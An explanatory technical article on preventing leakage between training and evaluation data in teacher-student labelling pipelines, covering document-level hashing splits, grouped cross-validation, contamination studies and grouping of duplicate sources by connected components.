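# Keeping Evaluation Data Independent of Training Data When a Model Writes the Labels

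## What does independence mean when a model writes the labels?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam or not spam, hateful or not, and suitable or unsuitable for a ten-year-old. Developers build one by showing a model many examples, each with the right category, or *label*, attached, and adjusting the model until its answers match the labels. People once wrote most labels by hand, but developers now often use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. The model that writes the labels is the *teacher*, and the model that learns from them, usually much smaller, is the *student*. A label from the teacher is a *synthetic label*. A *gold label* is one that developers obtained without the teacher, usually from people, and treat as the reference answer.

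Developers measure how good the student is by running it on labeled texts and counting how often its labels match. The result is evidence about future texts only if the evaluation data are independent of everything used to build the student. The same is true for filters, which select the text to keep in a collection, and for probes, which are small classifiers that take another model's internal state as input.

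### Training, validation and test data

The usual precaution is to divide the labelled data into three parts. Developers use the *training set* to adjust the model's internal numbers, and the *validation set* to compare versions, choose settings and decide when to stop training. The *test set*, or *held-out set*, supplies the final score. The tutorial *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) reserves "test" for data that play no role in development, and counts anything used for tuning or early stopping as *development data*. When a teacher model writes the labels, development data also include the examples that developers looked at while writing the teacher's instructions.

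A score on development data is too high because the same examples were used to train the model or to choose between versions of it. A student model that only stored each training passage with its label would score 100% on the training set but could only guess the labels of new passages. Real models learn general patterns along with peculiarities of the training examples, and both raise their scores on those examples. The validation set has a milder version of the problem. If developers compare twenty versions and keep the one with the best validation score, that version is probably good, but it was probably also lucky on those items, and the luck does not carry over to new ones.

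In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) measured how much this sort of reuse raises test scores. Across eight tabular datasets and three types of model, Sharma compared each flawed run with a clean run on the same split. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%. Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training set, labels included, raised AUC by 1.5 percentage points on average. The rise was 2.6 points for random forests and under 0.7 for logistic regression, which cannot isolate single examples as easily. Using the test labels to help choose the model's input features added 1.9 points. Rescaling the columns with averages from the full dataset, a textbook mistake, made no measurable difference.

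These numbers are modest, partly because several datasets were so easy that the clean score was already close to the maximum. The experiment used no language models or text data, so it is better evidence for the direction of the error in a teacher-student pipeline than for its size.

### From documents to a score

In an invented example, a team wants a classifier that flags passages of medical advice in news articles. It collects 2,000 articles and gives each a *document identifier*, a fixed number that stays with everything cut from that article. It then cuts each article into about twenty passages, making 40,000 *rows* (a row is one labelled item). The team writes a prompt explaining what counts as medical advice, and the teacher labels every row. The team trains the student on rows from 1,400 articles, uses rows from another 200 to choose settings, and keeps the 8,000 rows from the remaining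 400 as the held-out set. The student's answer matches the label on 94% of the held-out rows, which the team reports as 94% accuracy.

The team used a teacher model because human labels are expensive. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) puts the cost of labelling a TikTok comment at 8.3 cents for a human and about a tenth of a cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Labelling all 25,974 comments cost $28 with GPT-5.2 and would have cost about $2,160 at the human rate. The saving depends on the teacher. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates at most a quarter of a cent per example for a model that researchers run themselves, but about 36 cents for GPT-5.2 Pro, not far from the 41 pence per example for labels from three crowdworkers.

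The reason to train a student when the teacher can already do the task is again money, at a larger scale. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted to pick out the elementary-school material in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text with 6.95 billion samples. They queried their teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with several prompts per sample, at a total cost of $0.0066 per sample. Labeling the whole collection this way would have cost about $46 million, so they had the teacher label only a subset and trained classifiers on those labels. They ran a very light classifier over the rest first, then one about fifty times as expensive on the roughly 266 million samples that remained.

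Classifiers trained on model-written labels can perform well. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, describes a project by Horych that combined votes from several language models to produce 48,330 labels for media bias, about ten times as many as in existing human-labelled sets. Classifiers trained only on those labels performed nearly as well as models trained on expert labels, or better.

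### Texts, labels and choices

The team's 94% is a fraction:

accuracy = (number of held-out rows where f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n

Here xᵢ is a held-out passage, yᵢ is the label used for scoring, f is the finished student, and n is 8,000. Information from development can leak into the passages xᵢ, the labels yᵢ, or the choice of f, and fixing one of these leaks does not fix the others.

If passages from one article are in both the training set and the held-out set, the student has already been trained on the article's subject, names and phrasing. The team avoided this by splitting the data by document identifier, so each article was entirely in one set. The team still has less evidence than its row count suggests. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 snippets of brain recording from 30 people are still only 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. By the same reasoning, the team's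 8,000 held-out rows are only 400 independent units, one per article, so the uncertainty around the 94% is wider than it would be with 8,000 independent rows.

The teacher wrote the held-out labels as well as the training labels. Suppose it flags any sentence that mentions a dose, including a report from an inquest that the dead man had taken forty tablets. The student learns this pattern, and each such sentence counts as a success because the held-out labels follow the same pattern. The 94% is therefore *teacher agreement*, the share of rows on which the student gives the teacher's label, whether or not that label is right. Moving articles between the training and held-out sets cannot change that.

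Gold labels can provide a reference independent of the model that labels the training data. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* kept 1,200 gold items for evaluation and out of training, although GPT-5.2 had labelled them too. In the media-bias project, the students beat their teachers by 5 to 9% on a measure of classification quality. Showing this requires an outside reference, because no student can outscore its teacher on a test where the teacher's answers are the answer key.

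Suppose the team tried six prompts for the teacher and ten cut-off points for the student, and kept the combination that scored best on the 400 held-out articles. Those articles are no longer independent evaluation data, even though the student never trained on them, because the team chose the combination for doing well on them. Using gold labels would not fix this.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) suggests that the effect can be as large as that of copied texts. The study compared flawed and clean procedures on 2,047 tabular datasets. Choosing among model configurations by their test scores raised AUC by 4 points on average and inflated the result on 92% of datasets. Repeating training from ten random starting points and keeping the best run added 4.5 points. The gain from random starts disappeared at about 5,000 rows, so a large test set gives some protection. Roth leaves open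 whether the effects are as large for text.

In a real pipeline, Li and colleagues kept their evaluation texts out of classifier training but still used them to make a design choice. They checked their filter on CommonCoreText, 460 passages with known school grades, and used the same passages to compare measures of reading difficulty and choose the best one for their first filtering step. The finished filter let through none of the CommonCoreText passages above grade 5. When they applied it without retuning to WeeBit, an outside set of graded texts, it let through 2.48% of 6,000 passages. The reuse probably did little harm, since the two sets contain different material, about half of the WeeBit passages that got through were debris from web scraping, and only three clearly contained ideas above the grade limit. Readers could not have known this without the WeeBit test.

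Splitting by article kept the texts xᵢ in the team's evaluation independent of the training data, but it did not change the labels yᵢ or f. Even for the texts, it works only to the extent that different identifiers correspond to different sources.

The discussion so far assumes that people wrote the articles and the teacher added only the labels. A team can also ask a model to write the text, with a prompt such as "write 20,000 short news passages, half of them containing medical advice". Both kinds of data are often called "synthetic data", which can cause confusion. If the teacher only labels real text, the passages exist independently of it, and a doctor can label them later. A fully generated passage comes from the same request as its label and has no source article for an identifier to point to. The held-out passages also resemble the training passages in whatever way the model and the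 prompt make them alike.

### Leakage and contamination

The general name for these failures is *leakage*. The formative account, *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012), defines it as the introduction of information about the target (the thing to be predicted) that a model should not have. As a remedy, it proposes a "learn-predict separation", a strict line between what the model learns from and what it must predict. For a teacher and a student, it is convenient to define leakage as any route by which information about the held-out set reaches the system under evaluation.

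Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sorted leakage into eight types under three heads:

- *No clean separation of training and test data.* Researchers have no test set at all, preprocess both sets together, select features on both, or leave duplicates that land on both sides.
- *Illegitimate features.* An input gives the answer away, as when a model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs.
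- *A test set that does not match the scientific claim.* The test data are older than the training data, or depend on them (tissue from one patient on both sides), or form a skewed sample, for instance one without the borderline cases.

None of the eight types is about who wrote the labels, but Kapoor and Narayanan's general definition covers that case. They describe leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. In the invented example, the link between mentioning a dose and counting as medical advice is such a relationship, because the teacher introduced it and it would not hold among passages that a doctor had labelled.

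Leakage is common even without teacher models. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey drew on 22 earlier reviews and found 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields when it was last updated in May 2024. They call their survey a lower bound because it was not a systematic search and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews* (Jerdee, 2025), a Princeton thesis that used language models to sift five million papers, roughly doubled the number of known cases and pointed to thousands more. These counts do not give a rate for machine learning as a whole, since reviewers tend to look where they suspect trouble, but the consequences of leakage can be serious. In civil war prediction, complex models did no better than decades-old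 logistic regression once Kapoor and Narayanan had corrected the leakage.

*Contamination* is the narrower case in which test items, or close versions of them, were in a model's training data. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines contamination as exact if a test item also appears in the training data, and as syntactic if the training data contain the item in a changed form, such as with different punctuation, a synonym or a paraphrase. Chen and colleagues count the syntactic kind as contamination, but researchers disagree about whether it should count, because it is hard to tell recall from reasoning when the wording has changed.

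In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Up to ten copies barely changed the share of problems solved, but at around a hundred it jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. The models had memorised solutions and learned no mathematics that carried over to the altered problems. The largest had only 344 million parameters, so the threshold of around a hundred copies is unlikely to hold for a frontier model.

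A teacher-student pipeline has two models whose training data may contain the test items. Developers can search the data they used to train the student, but they can seldom search the teacher's because, as Chen and colleagues note, many makers of large language models keep their training data secret.

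## Why split by document, and how is it done?

Passages from the same article share a subject, names and phrasing, and often a label too, because an article about medicines is more likely to contain medical advice than one about football. If sixteen of an article's twenty passages are in the training set and the other four are in the held-out set, the student can get those four right partly by recognising the article, which it cannot do with a new article.

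scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, part of the manual for a widely used Python library, explains the problem in statistical terms. The usual evaluation methods assume that all samples come from one process with no memory of the samples before. Data that arrive in groups break the assumption, as when a medical dataset has several samples from each patient.

Data can also be split by other groups, such as people or dates. In the teaching notebook *cross validation grouping*, which uses 1,797 digits handwritten by 13 people, a classifier scores better when shuffling puts each person's digits in both the training and evaluation sets than when each person's digits stay together. Google's *Repeatable splitting* (2018), a lab exercise on flight data, groups by date. Flights on the same day are highly correlated, so splitting by date prevents the leakage that a random split of flights would cause.

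### How many held-out rows have siblings in training?

Call two rows *siblings* if they come from the same document. Suppose developers ignore documents and put each row in the held-out set with probability f. A held-out row from a document with k rows has no sibling in the development data only if the other k − 1 rows all landed in the held-out set as well. The chance of that is

P(no sibling in the development data) = f^(k − 1)

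With a fifth of the rows held out (f = 0.2), the numbers are:

| Rows per document (k) | Chance that a held-out row has no sibling in the development data | Average number of siblings there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 3.2 |
| 10 | about 1 in 2 million | 7.2 |
| 20 | about 1 in 19 trillion | 15.2 |

A smaller held-out set makes matters worse. At f = 0.1, only 1% of held-out rows from three-row documents are free of siblings.

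The team's articles have about twenty passages each. If the team had split its 40,000 rows at random, nearly every one of the 8,000 held-out rows would have shared its article with rows in the development data, about fifteen on average. Dropping the affected rows afterwards would not have repaired the score, because almost no held-out rows would have remained.

### The procedure

The remedy is to assign whole documents to a side instead of rows:

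1. Choose an identifier that names the source document and will not change.
2. Assign each identifier to the training, validation or held-out set, using a hash of the identifier.
3. Only then cut the documents into rows.
4. Give every row its document's identifier and its document's side.
5. Save a *manifest*, a file that lists the identifiers on each side.

Write D_train, D_val and D_test for the sets of identifiers that occur among the rows of each part. No two of them may share a member:

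D_train ∩ D_val = D_train ∩ D_test = D_val ∩ D_test = ∅

The condition applies only to identifiers, so it still holds when the original document is in the training set and a reprint with a different identifier is in the held-out set.

The obvious identifier for a document is often slightly wrong. Avram and Ţurcaş (2026), in *CHiPS*, trained classifiers to recognise who wrote Romanian texts. Their main collection had 400 files, but some works were divided into several files. Splitting by file name could have put part one of a memoir in the training set and part two in the test set. They therefore built the identifier from the author and the base title, dropping any suffix for the part, and got 392 groups. They assigned whole groups to the three sets and released a manifest, a JSON file recording which group each file belongs to. When a held-out work had several files, they averaged the classifier's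 outputs over them so that each work counted once in the score.

A *hash function* turns any string into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same string. Lee, in *How do we make data splits repeatable?*, divides the number by ten and looks at the remainder: 0 to 7 means training, 8 validation and 9 test. For the team's proportions, the rule could be

b = SHA-256(salt + identifier) mod 100

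with values of b from 0 to 19 for the held-out set, 20 to 29 for validation and 30 to 99 for training. SHA-256 is a standard hash function that gives the same result on every machine. The *salt* is a fixed piece of text, such as "medical-advice-v1", that lets a later project draw a different split from the same identifiers. Lee's code example uses Python's built-in hash() instead, which is a trap: by default it gives strings new values each time Python starts.

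For a document split, the hash should take the document identifier and the salt, and nothing that varies between sibling passages. Google's *Practical Considerations*, a page from a machine learning course, suggests hashing each example and warns that the inputs must not change between runs. If each example is a single passage, the split is repeatable, but siblings have different hashes and scatter across the sets. Lee's suggestion that developers without a suitable column can join all the columns and hash the result has the same problem. The hash should also leave out the document's text, or correcting a typo could move an article from one set to another. Lee advises against hashing labels or anything correlated with them, since the sets could then end up with different mixes of labels.

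A hash does not give exact proportions. With 2,000 articles and a 20% share, the held-out set will have 400 articles on average, with a standard deviation of about 18. The number of rows varies more if some documents are much longer than others.

Splitting the documents before cutting them into passages is safer, although splitting afterwards can also work if developers still split by document identifier. Once the passages are rows in a table, an ordinary splitting function will shuffle them and can put passages from the same document in both sets. Scikit-learn's train_test_split, for example, takes no document identifiers. Developers also need to know which documents are held out before they start reading passages to write the teacher's prompt.

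### When the corpus grows

The common alternative to a hash is a *seeded shuffle*. Developers give the random number generator a fixed starting number, called the seed, then shuffle the list of documents and take the first fifth as the held-out set. Repeating the shuffle with the same seed and the same list gives the same split.

Reusing the seed does not preserve the split when the list of articles changes. If the team adds 100 articles and shuffles all 2,100 with the old seed, the result is roughly a new random draw. About 320 of the 400 articles in the old held-out set move into the development data, and almost as many move the other way. If the team then tests last month's student on the new held-out set, about three quarters of the test articles are ones the team used to build that student. Training a new student from scratch avoids part of the problem, but the teacher's prompt may still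 contain examples from articles that are now in the test set.

If a hash of each article's identifier determines its set, adding 100 new articles doesn't move any old ones. About 20 of the new articles go into the held-out set, and the rest go into the other two. A second instalment of an old article goes into the same set as the first if it has the same identifier.

A fixed random seed may not reproduce a split even when the data stay the same. O'Reilly's *Repeatable sampling of data sets in BigQuery for machine learning* points out that BigQuery, Google's database service, does not guarantee the order of the rows it returns, so a seeded generator can assign the same random numbers to different rows. Sorting the data first would help but is not always possible, so the guide recommends hashing the field developers want to split on. Guy and Asfaw's *Getting Deterministic Results from Spark's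 randomSplit Function* describes a similar fault in Spark, a system for processing large datasets, whose random split can vary between runs despite a fixed seed.

A manifest removes most of the difference between the two methods. A seeded shuffle works well if the team saves the first split and shuffles only the new articles. The hash is more convenient because two people can get the same split without exchanging a file. But the hash depends on the identifiers, so a team that switches from web addresses to database numbers will get a new split, and it may not notice without the old manifest.

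Some projects use a hash to rank documents instead of sorting them into bins, so that each split has an exact number of documents. *LatentPort* (2026), a study of moving memory from one language model to another, ordered web documents by a SHA-256 key and took the first 128 for fitting and the next 32 for validation. Ranking is less stable than binning because a new document can enter high in the order and push another one out, so *LatentPort* froze the list of chosen documents. When a second experiment drew on a larger pool, it used a new salt and excluded all documents from the first experiment and any others with exactly the same text.

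### Grouped cross-validation

A single held-out set gives an unreliable estimate when there are few documents. Holding out a fifth of 35 documents leaves seven for testing, and one unusual document can shift the score. *Cross-validation* uses every document for testing once. Developers divide the documents into, for example, five parts called *folds*, train on four, test on the fifth, repeat until each fold has been used for testing, and average the five scores.

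Ordinary cross-validation assigns individual rows to folds, so every round has the sibling problem with f = 0.2. *Grouped* cross-validation assigns whole documents. scikit-learn provides it as GroupKFold, which takes a list giving each row's group. In the manual's example, ten samples from three people go into three folds, and the test sets have four, three and three samples. Folds can differ in size because each group must stay whole. By default, the function tries to give each fold a similar number of rows. With shuffling on, it balances the number of groups instead and ignores their size, so one book among short articles can make a fold much larger than the rest.

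Rare labels can also be spread unevenly across folds. If 3% of passages contain medical advice and most of those come from a few dozen articles, a fold may have hardly any, and the score for that category becomes erratic or undefined. *Stratified* grouped cross-validation (StratifiedGroupKFold) is designed to keep label proportions similar across folds while leaving each group whole, but if one article holds half of the positive passages, no arrangement will balance the folds. The method also needs the labels, so the team could not run it until the teacher had finished, whereas the team can hash identifiers on the first day.

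According to the manual, the developers introduced stratification to keep folds from having no examples of a class, which is an engineering problem rather than a statistical one. Stratified folds are more alike than random ones, so the spread between their scores can make the result look more certain than it is. Developers who use cross-validation to choose settings still need a separate held-out set for the final score.

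### What the change does to scores

The drop can be very large. Wesley (2026), in *Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers*, trained small classifiers on pairs of person and place names from old newspaper articles. The "at" label records whether the person had been at the place at some point (three possible answers), and the "isAt" label records whether the text describes the person as physically there (yes or no). The English data had 307 pairs from only 35 articles. Wesley ran five-fold cross-validation twice, splitting first by pair and then by article. The score is the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes, so guessing gets a third on "at" and a half on "isAt".

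| Classifier and relation | Split by pair | Split by article | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees, "at" | 73.0% | 36.3% | 33.3% |
| Random forest, "at" | 70.9% | 37.2% | 33.3% |
| Extra trees, "isAt" | 80.7% | 52.7% | 50.0% |
| Logistic regression, "at" | 54.2% | 39.5% | 33.3% |

The gaps run from 15 to 37 points. Under the article split, the two methods built from decision trees were barely better than guessing, so nearly all of their accuracy above chance under the pair split had depended on other pairs from the same article. The split also changes which method scores higher. On "at", extra trees beat logistic regression by 19 points when Wesley split by pair but lost by 3 when he split by article. In the competition's official test, Wesley's three entries scored between 36% and 40% on the English "at" relation, in line with the classifiers' scores under the article split.

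Wesley's explanation for the leak, that people and places recur across articles in the same newspaper, can't be complete, because the same mayor can still appear on both sides of a document split. The split does keep all pairs from one article on the same side, and those pairs share some inputs exactly. For instance, two pairs that involve the same town share the town's position in the article, which was among the most important inputs. Tree-based methods can use these exact matches to identify an article. Logistic regression, which gives each input one weight, is worse at this. Sharma's experiment with copied rows showed the same difference between the two kinds of model.

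Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, found a smaller effect in a much larger dataset and broke the score down by source. The data are 1.26 million purchase lines from the state governments of California and Washington, such as "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT", and the task is to assign each a standard product code. The natural way to group the lines is by item text, because organisations buy the same products repeatedly. After a random split, 60.7% of test rows in the California data and 61.2% in the Washington data had a text that was already in the training set, ignoring case, punctuation and spacing.

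On the California data, the best of the simpler classifiers, naive Bayes, gave the right code for 56.0% of the test rows with a familiar text and 31.9% of those with a new one. The overall score is the average of the two, weighted by the share s of familiar rows:

accuracy = s × (accuracy on seen text) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on novel text)

Gupta trained the classifier on a sample of the training set, which reduced s to 58.2%. The reported accuracy of 45.9% is the weighted average 0.582 × 56.0 + 0.418 × 31.9, which is about 10 points below the accuracy on one kind of row and 14 points above the accuracy on the other.

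The 24-point gap between seen and novel text probably overstates the effect of the leak. When Gupta kept all rows with the same text on one side of the split and trained again, accuracy was 40.8%, only 5.1 points below the leaky score. Gupta gives two reasons for the small drop. Grouping by text leaves near-duplicates and shared brand names on both sides, and it makes the training set more varied, which helps the classifier. The sibling formula suggests a third reason. After a random split, a text that occurs ten times almost never has all its copies in the test set, so the "novel" rows are nearly all one-off purchases, which are probably harder to classify. In a grouped split, common items can be novel too.

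Across three simple classifiers, four levels of detail in the codes and both states, the leaky split raised accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points. The rises were largest for a method that looks up the most similar training text and copies its code, as one would expect when the most similar text is often identical. On the Washington data, the leaky split put this method ahead of DistilBERT, a small neural language model, by 87.5% to 87.1%. With the texts grouped, DistilBERT was 3.6 points ahead.

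Gupta also had some evidence from a commercial product, where human reviewers accepted 32.4% of 1,084 suggested codes, close to the 31.9% for novel text. The product uses the classifier only when it finds no exact match among earlier purchases, so these were the one-off items. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because Gupta owns the product, the codes were different, and acceptance rates varied by about nine points between the three customers.

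Splitting by document does not always go far enough. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, used 120 software projects to predict which lines of code programmers would remove sooner. The measure is *concordance*, the share of pairs of lines that the model puts in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. Each line is a row and its file is the obvious document. An early classifier, tested on lines split by file, did so well that Gurov did not believe the result, and compared several ways of splitting the same lines:

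| How Gurov separated the lines | Concordance for removal |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By commit (one batch of changes) or by directory | about 0.75 |
| Training on the past, testing on the following half-year | 0.72 |

Programmers add code in commits that touch many files at once. Lines from one commit share a purpose, and of those that programmers later delete, two thirds are removed in a single later commit. Splitting by file puts lines from the same commit in both the training and evaluation sets. Gurov first suspected that shared deletions were the main cause of the leak, but keeping all the lines of each deletion together lowered concordance only to 0.77, so the shared origin mattered more. Comparing lines only with others from the same project did not remove the leak either, since concordance was 0.71 with a file split and 0.61 with a split forward in time. The leak was about half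 as large for small edits as for deletions.

An average can also hide where the damage is. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the vectors that a small language model uses to score each possible next word.

The probes had to tell whether a word belonged to each of 35 categories, such as animals. The model's vocabulary has separate entries for variants such as "dog" and "Dog", and with a random split, 37% of the test words that belonged to a category had a variant in the training set. When He and colleagues kept variants on the same side of the split, median accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 84.1%. But accuracy for one category dropped to 50%, the same as guessing. That category had 24 entries from just 14 words, and the probe had learned nothing about it except the variants.

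Measuring how much splitting by document lowers a score requires running both splits on the same authors. *BERT in Plutarch's Shadows* (Yamshchikov, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2022) compared the splits on different sets of authors. The paper trained a language model to identify who wrote ancient Greek sentences. The model scored 80% when the data was split by sentence and 83.8% when it was split by document, and the paper concluded that the sentence split was valid. But a document split needs at least two documents per author, so the paper dropped every author with only one. Random guessing rose from 6% to 11.2%, which implies about nine authors instead of seventeen categories, and a naive Bayes classifier that only counts common words rose from 43% to 75.8%. The second test was much easier, which hides any loss from separating the documents.

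Developers therefore cannot correct a score from a row split by subtracting a fixed amount. The inflation depends on how many test rows have siblings in training, how much the siblings share, and how well the model can exploit the overlap. Changing the split can also change the variety of the training data and the difficulty of the test. For these reasons, Gupta concludes that developers should correct the split and rerun the evaluation.

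### Choosing the unit

The right unit depends on where the team will use the student:

| Split unit | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Row | Performance on new passages from documents in the training data |
| Document | Performance on new documents from the same sources |
| Source, such as a newspaper, author or supplier | Performance on sources absent from the training data |
| Time | Performance on later material, including whatever recurs |

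A row split is correct when the classifier will label passages from the same articles it was trained on. This would be the case if the team had labelled half the passages in its 2,000 articles and wanted the student to label the other half. If the student will label new articles from the same newspapers, the team needs a document split. If the team plans to offer the classifier to other newspapers, it should hold out whole newspapers. When a model wrote the texts, they may have to be split by the brief they were written from. In a pilot for *SHELF* (2026), a document-level split put versions of 598 out of 600 briefs on both sides.

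Splitting by a coarser unit can lower the score or raise it. On the California purchases, naive Bayes scored 40.8% with texts grouped and 33.7% on suppliers absent from the training data. On the Washington purchases, the lookup method did better on new suppliers (83.5%) than on new texts (79.5%), because different sellers list the same products. Gupta left that overlap in deliberately, since a customer with new suppliers does buy some of the same things.

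To test on later periods, developers choose a cut-off date, train on data from before it and test on data from after it. Lee also mentions training on the first twenty days of every month and testing on the last five. Test days are then mostly not next to training days, but the training data include months later than most of the test data, so the score doesn't measure how well the student performs as data change over time. Results from a single cut-off can also be misleading. Across Gurov's five cut-off dates, concordance for removal ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on which projects were clearing out code at the time.

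## What if two identifiers share one source?

Splitting by document identifier can separate reprints of the same article. Suppose two newspapers in the team's collection printed the same agency report about painkillers. If one copy is in the held-out set, there is an 80% chance that the other is in the development data. The teacher has probably given both copies the same labels, mistakes included, so a student that memorised the development copy will score well on the held-out one.

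Besides reprints, two identifiers can share a source when websites mirror each other or publishers issue revised editions. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of old Polish texts, had the same newspaper issues under adjacent library identifiers, and a book that two libraries had scanned. A translation may share hardly any words with the original and still reveal the answer. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, had Chinese and English versions of the same stories, so they trained separate probes for each language. Otherwise, a story could have appeared in the training data in one language and in the test data in the other.

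Two documents can also share only one passage. If a newspaper prints "ask your doctor before taking any medicine" under every health article, that sentence becomes a row from each of hundreds of documents on both sides of the split. Long quotations have the same effect. Rows with quite different texts can also share a reference answer.

### Second scans and shared forms

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. It is the standard test for programs that sort pages into types, such as invoice, letter or CV. In *Revising RVL-CDIP*, Larson, Nagy and colleagues (2026) reported about 35% duplication between the test and training sets, and found that accuracy fell when they removed the duplicates. In a longer follow-up audit, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) found that 14,076 of the 40,000 test pages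 (35.2%) have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The true share is probably higher, because their detector missed about one matching pair in six in a hand-checked sample.

Some of these pairs are two scans of the same page. Others are different documents made from one template, such as an order form filled in for two orders. Larson and Leach count template pairs as leakage because the task is to recognise the type of document, which depends mostly on layout. The same pair might be harmless for a classifier that judges what the customer is ordering. Templates also explain why the rate ranges from 82% for specifications and 69% for invoices to 4% for handwritten pages.

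Another random split would not help. The validation set overlaps with the training set at almost the same rate as the test set does (35.4%), so the duplicates are spread through the whole collection.

To measure the effect on scores, Larson and Leach rescored classifiers trained on the usual training set, using only the 25,923 test pages without a detected duplicate. Accuracy fell by 1.8 to 4.2 points. LayoutLMv3, a neural model that reads both the text and the page image, fell from 94.8% to 93.0%, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies fell from 88.9% to 84.7%. When they corrected wrong labels and retrained, the drop was 0.9 to 3.1 points.

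The remaining pages might have been harder, so Larson and Leach also tested models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP. Five models that classified the page image did about as well on the remaining pages as on the full set, or up to 1.4 points better. But two of the four large language models that read only the text lost more than 2 points, so difficulty may explain part of the drop for classifiers that rely on text.

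A few points is not much for a third of the test set, but the effect of overlap depends on the model. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond File-Level Splits*, trained music generators on MIDI files, which store music as notes. A collection may hold several performances or arrangements of one composition, each in its own file. In one set of training runs, 3.29% of the training excerpts came from other versions of the test pieces. In the comparison runs, unrelated music of the same length replaced those excerpts.

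Bai and colleagues measured the loss on the test pieces, which is lower when the model gives the correct next note a higher probability. Exposure to another version cut the loss by 30% for MIDI-GPT and by 20 to 27% for three other transformers, but by only 4 to 5% for two older kinds of network. The effect also grew with training. For MIDI-GPT, it was 4% after 5,000 updates, 14% after 10,000 and 30% after 20,000. They picked very similar pairs of versions, so the average effect across a whole collection would be smaller.

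An evaluation on unseen works therefore requires that no composition appear in both the training and evaluation data, even in different files. The team's equivalent of a composition is the underlying report, and its table has no column identifying that report.

### Shared reference answers

*Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (Grynets, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that translates database code from Oracle's dialect into PostgreSQL's. The agent stores its earlier attempts in a memory and looks up similar ones when it gets a new task. The researchers wanted to know whether this memory made the agent better at tasks it had not seen.

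For reference answers, they used software to match each Oracle snippet to an example on the same topic in the PostgreSQL documentation. This gave 1,833 pairs but only 664 distinct PostgreSQL examples, or *targets*, because many snippets matched the same one. The researchers had asked for a split by documentation family, but the script shuffled the pairs at random instead. As a result, 264 of the 367 test pairs (72%) had a target that also occurred in training. The project's leakage tests all passed because they compared the Oracle snippets and the pair identifiers but not the targets.

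The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the output resembles the target, not whether the code works. Memory raised it by 0.015 over the whole test set. On the 103 test pairs whose targets did not occur in training, the gain was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. Grynets and colleagues also wrote a program that uses no language model. It finds the most similar Oracle snippet in the training set and copies that snippet's target. This program scored 0.222, while the best version of the agent scored 0.163.

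The researchers then rebuilt the split to keep all pairs with the same target together. The copying program's score fell to 0.119, and it returned the exact reference on 0 test pairs, down from 47. When they reran the agent on the new split, they again found no clear benefit from memory.

### Grouping by connected components

To fix this, developers treat the collection as a graph. Each document is a *node*, and an *edge* joins two documents that share a source. A *connected component* is a set of documents connected by edges, directly or through other documents in the set, with no edges leading out of it. Developers assign each whole component, rather than each document, to one side of the split.

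Take five articles from the team's collection:

| Article | Newspaper | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | Courier | Agency report on painkillers |
| B | Herald | The same report, with an added box of dosage advice |
| C | Herald | Feature on flu that reuses the box |
| D | Herald | Football match report |
| E | Courier | Interview with a surgeon |

A and B share the report, and B and C share the box, so the edges are A–B and B–C. The components are {A, B, C}, {D} and {E}. A and C have no text in common, but they still have to stay together. If A were in the training set and C in the held-out set, putting B in training would reveal the box in C, and putting B in the held-out set would include the report from A there.

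A standard way to find the components is an algorithm called *union-find*:

1. Put every document in a group of its own.
2. Go through the edges one at a time. If an edge joins documents in two different groups, merge the groups.
3. When no edges are left, each group is a component. Write its name on every document and row inside it.
4. Assign the components to the training, validation and held-out sets, and save the assignment in the manifest.

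For the five articles, the edge A–B produces the group {A, B}, and the edge B–C adds C. Finding the edges is usually the hard part. Some come from records, such as an agency's story number or a link from a translation to its original, but others require a search for near-duplicate text.

Components vary in size, so splitting them 80/10/10 won't split the rows in exactly those proportions. Grynets and colleagues shuffled their 664 components and gave each one to whichever set was furthest below its target size. They aimed for a 60/20/20 split and got 1,097, 362 and 374 pairs. With thousands of small components, a plain shuffle comes close enough. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) has 13,338 components, and randomly assigning 80% of them to training put 81% of the images there.

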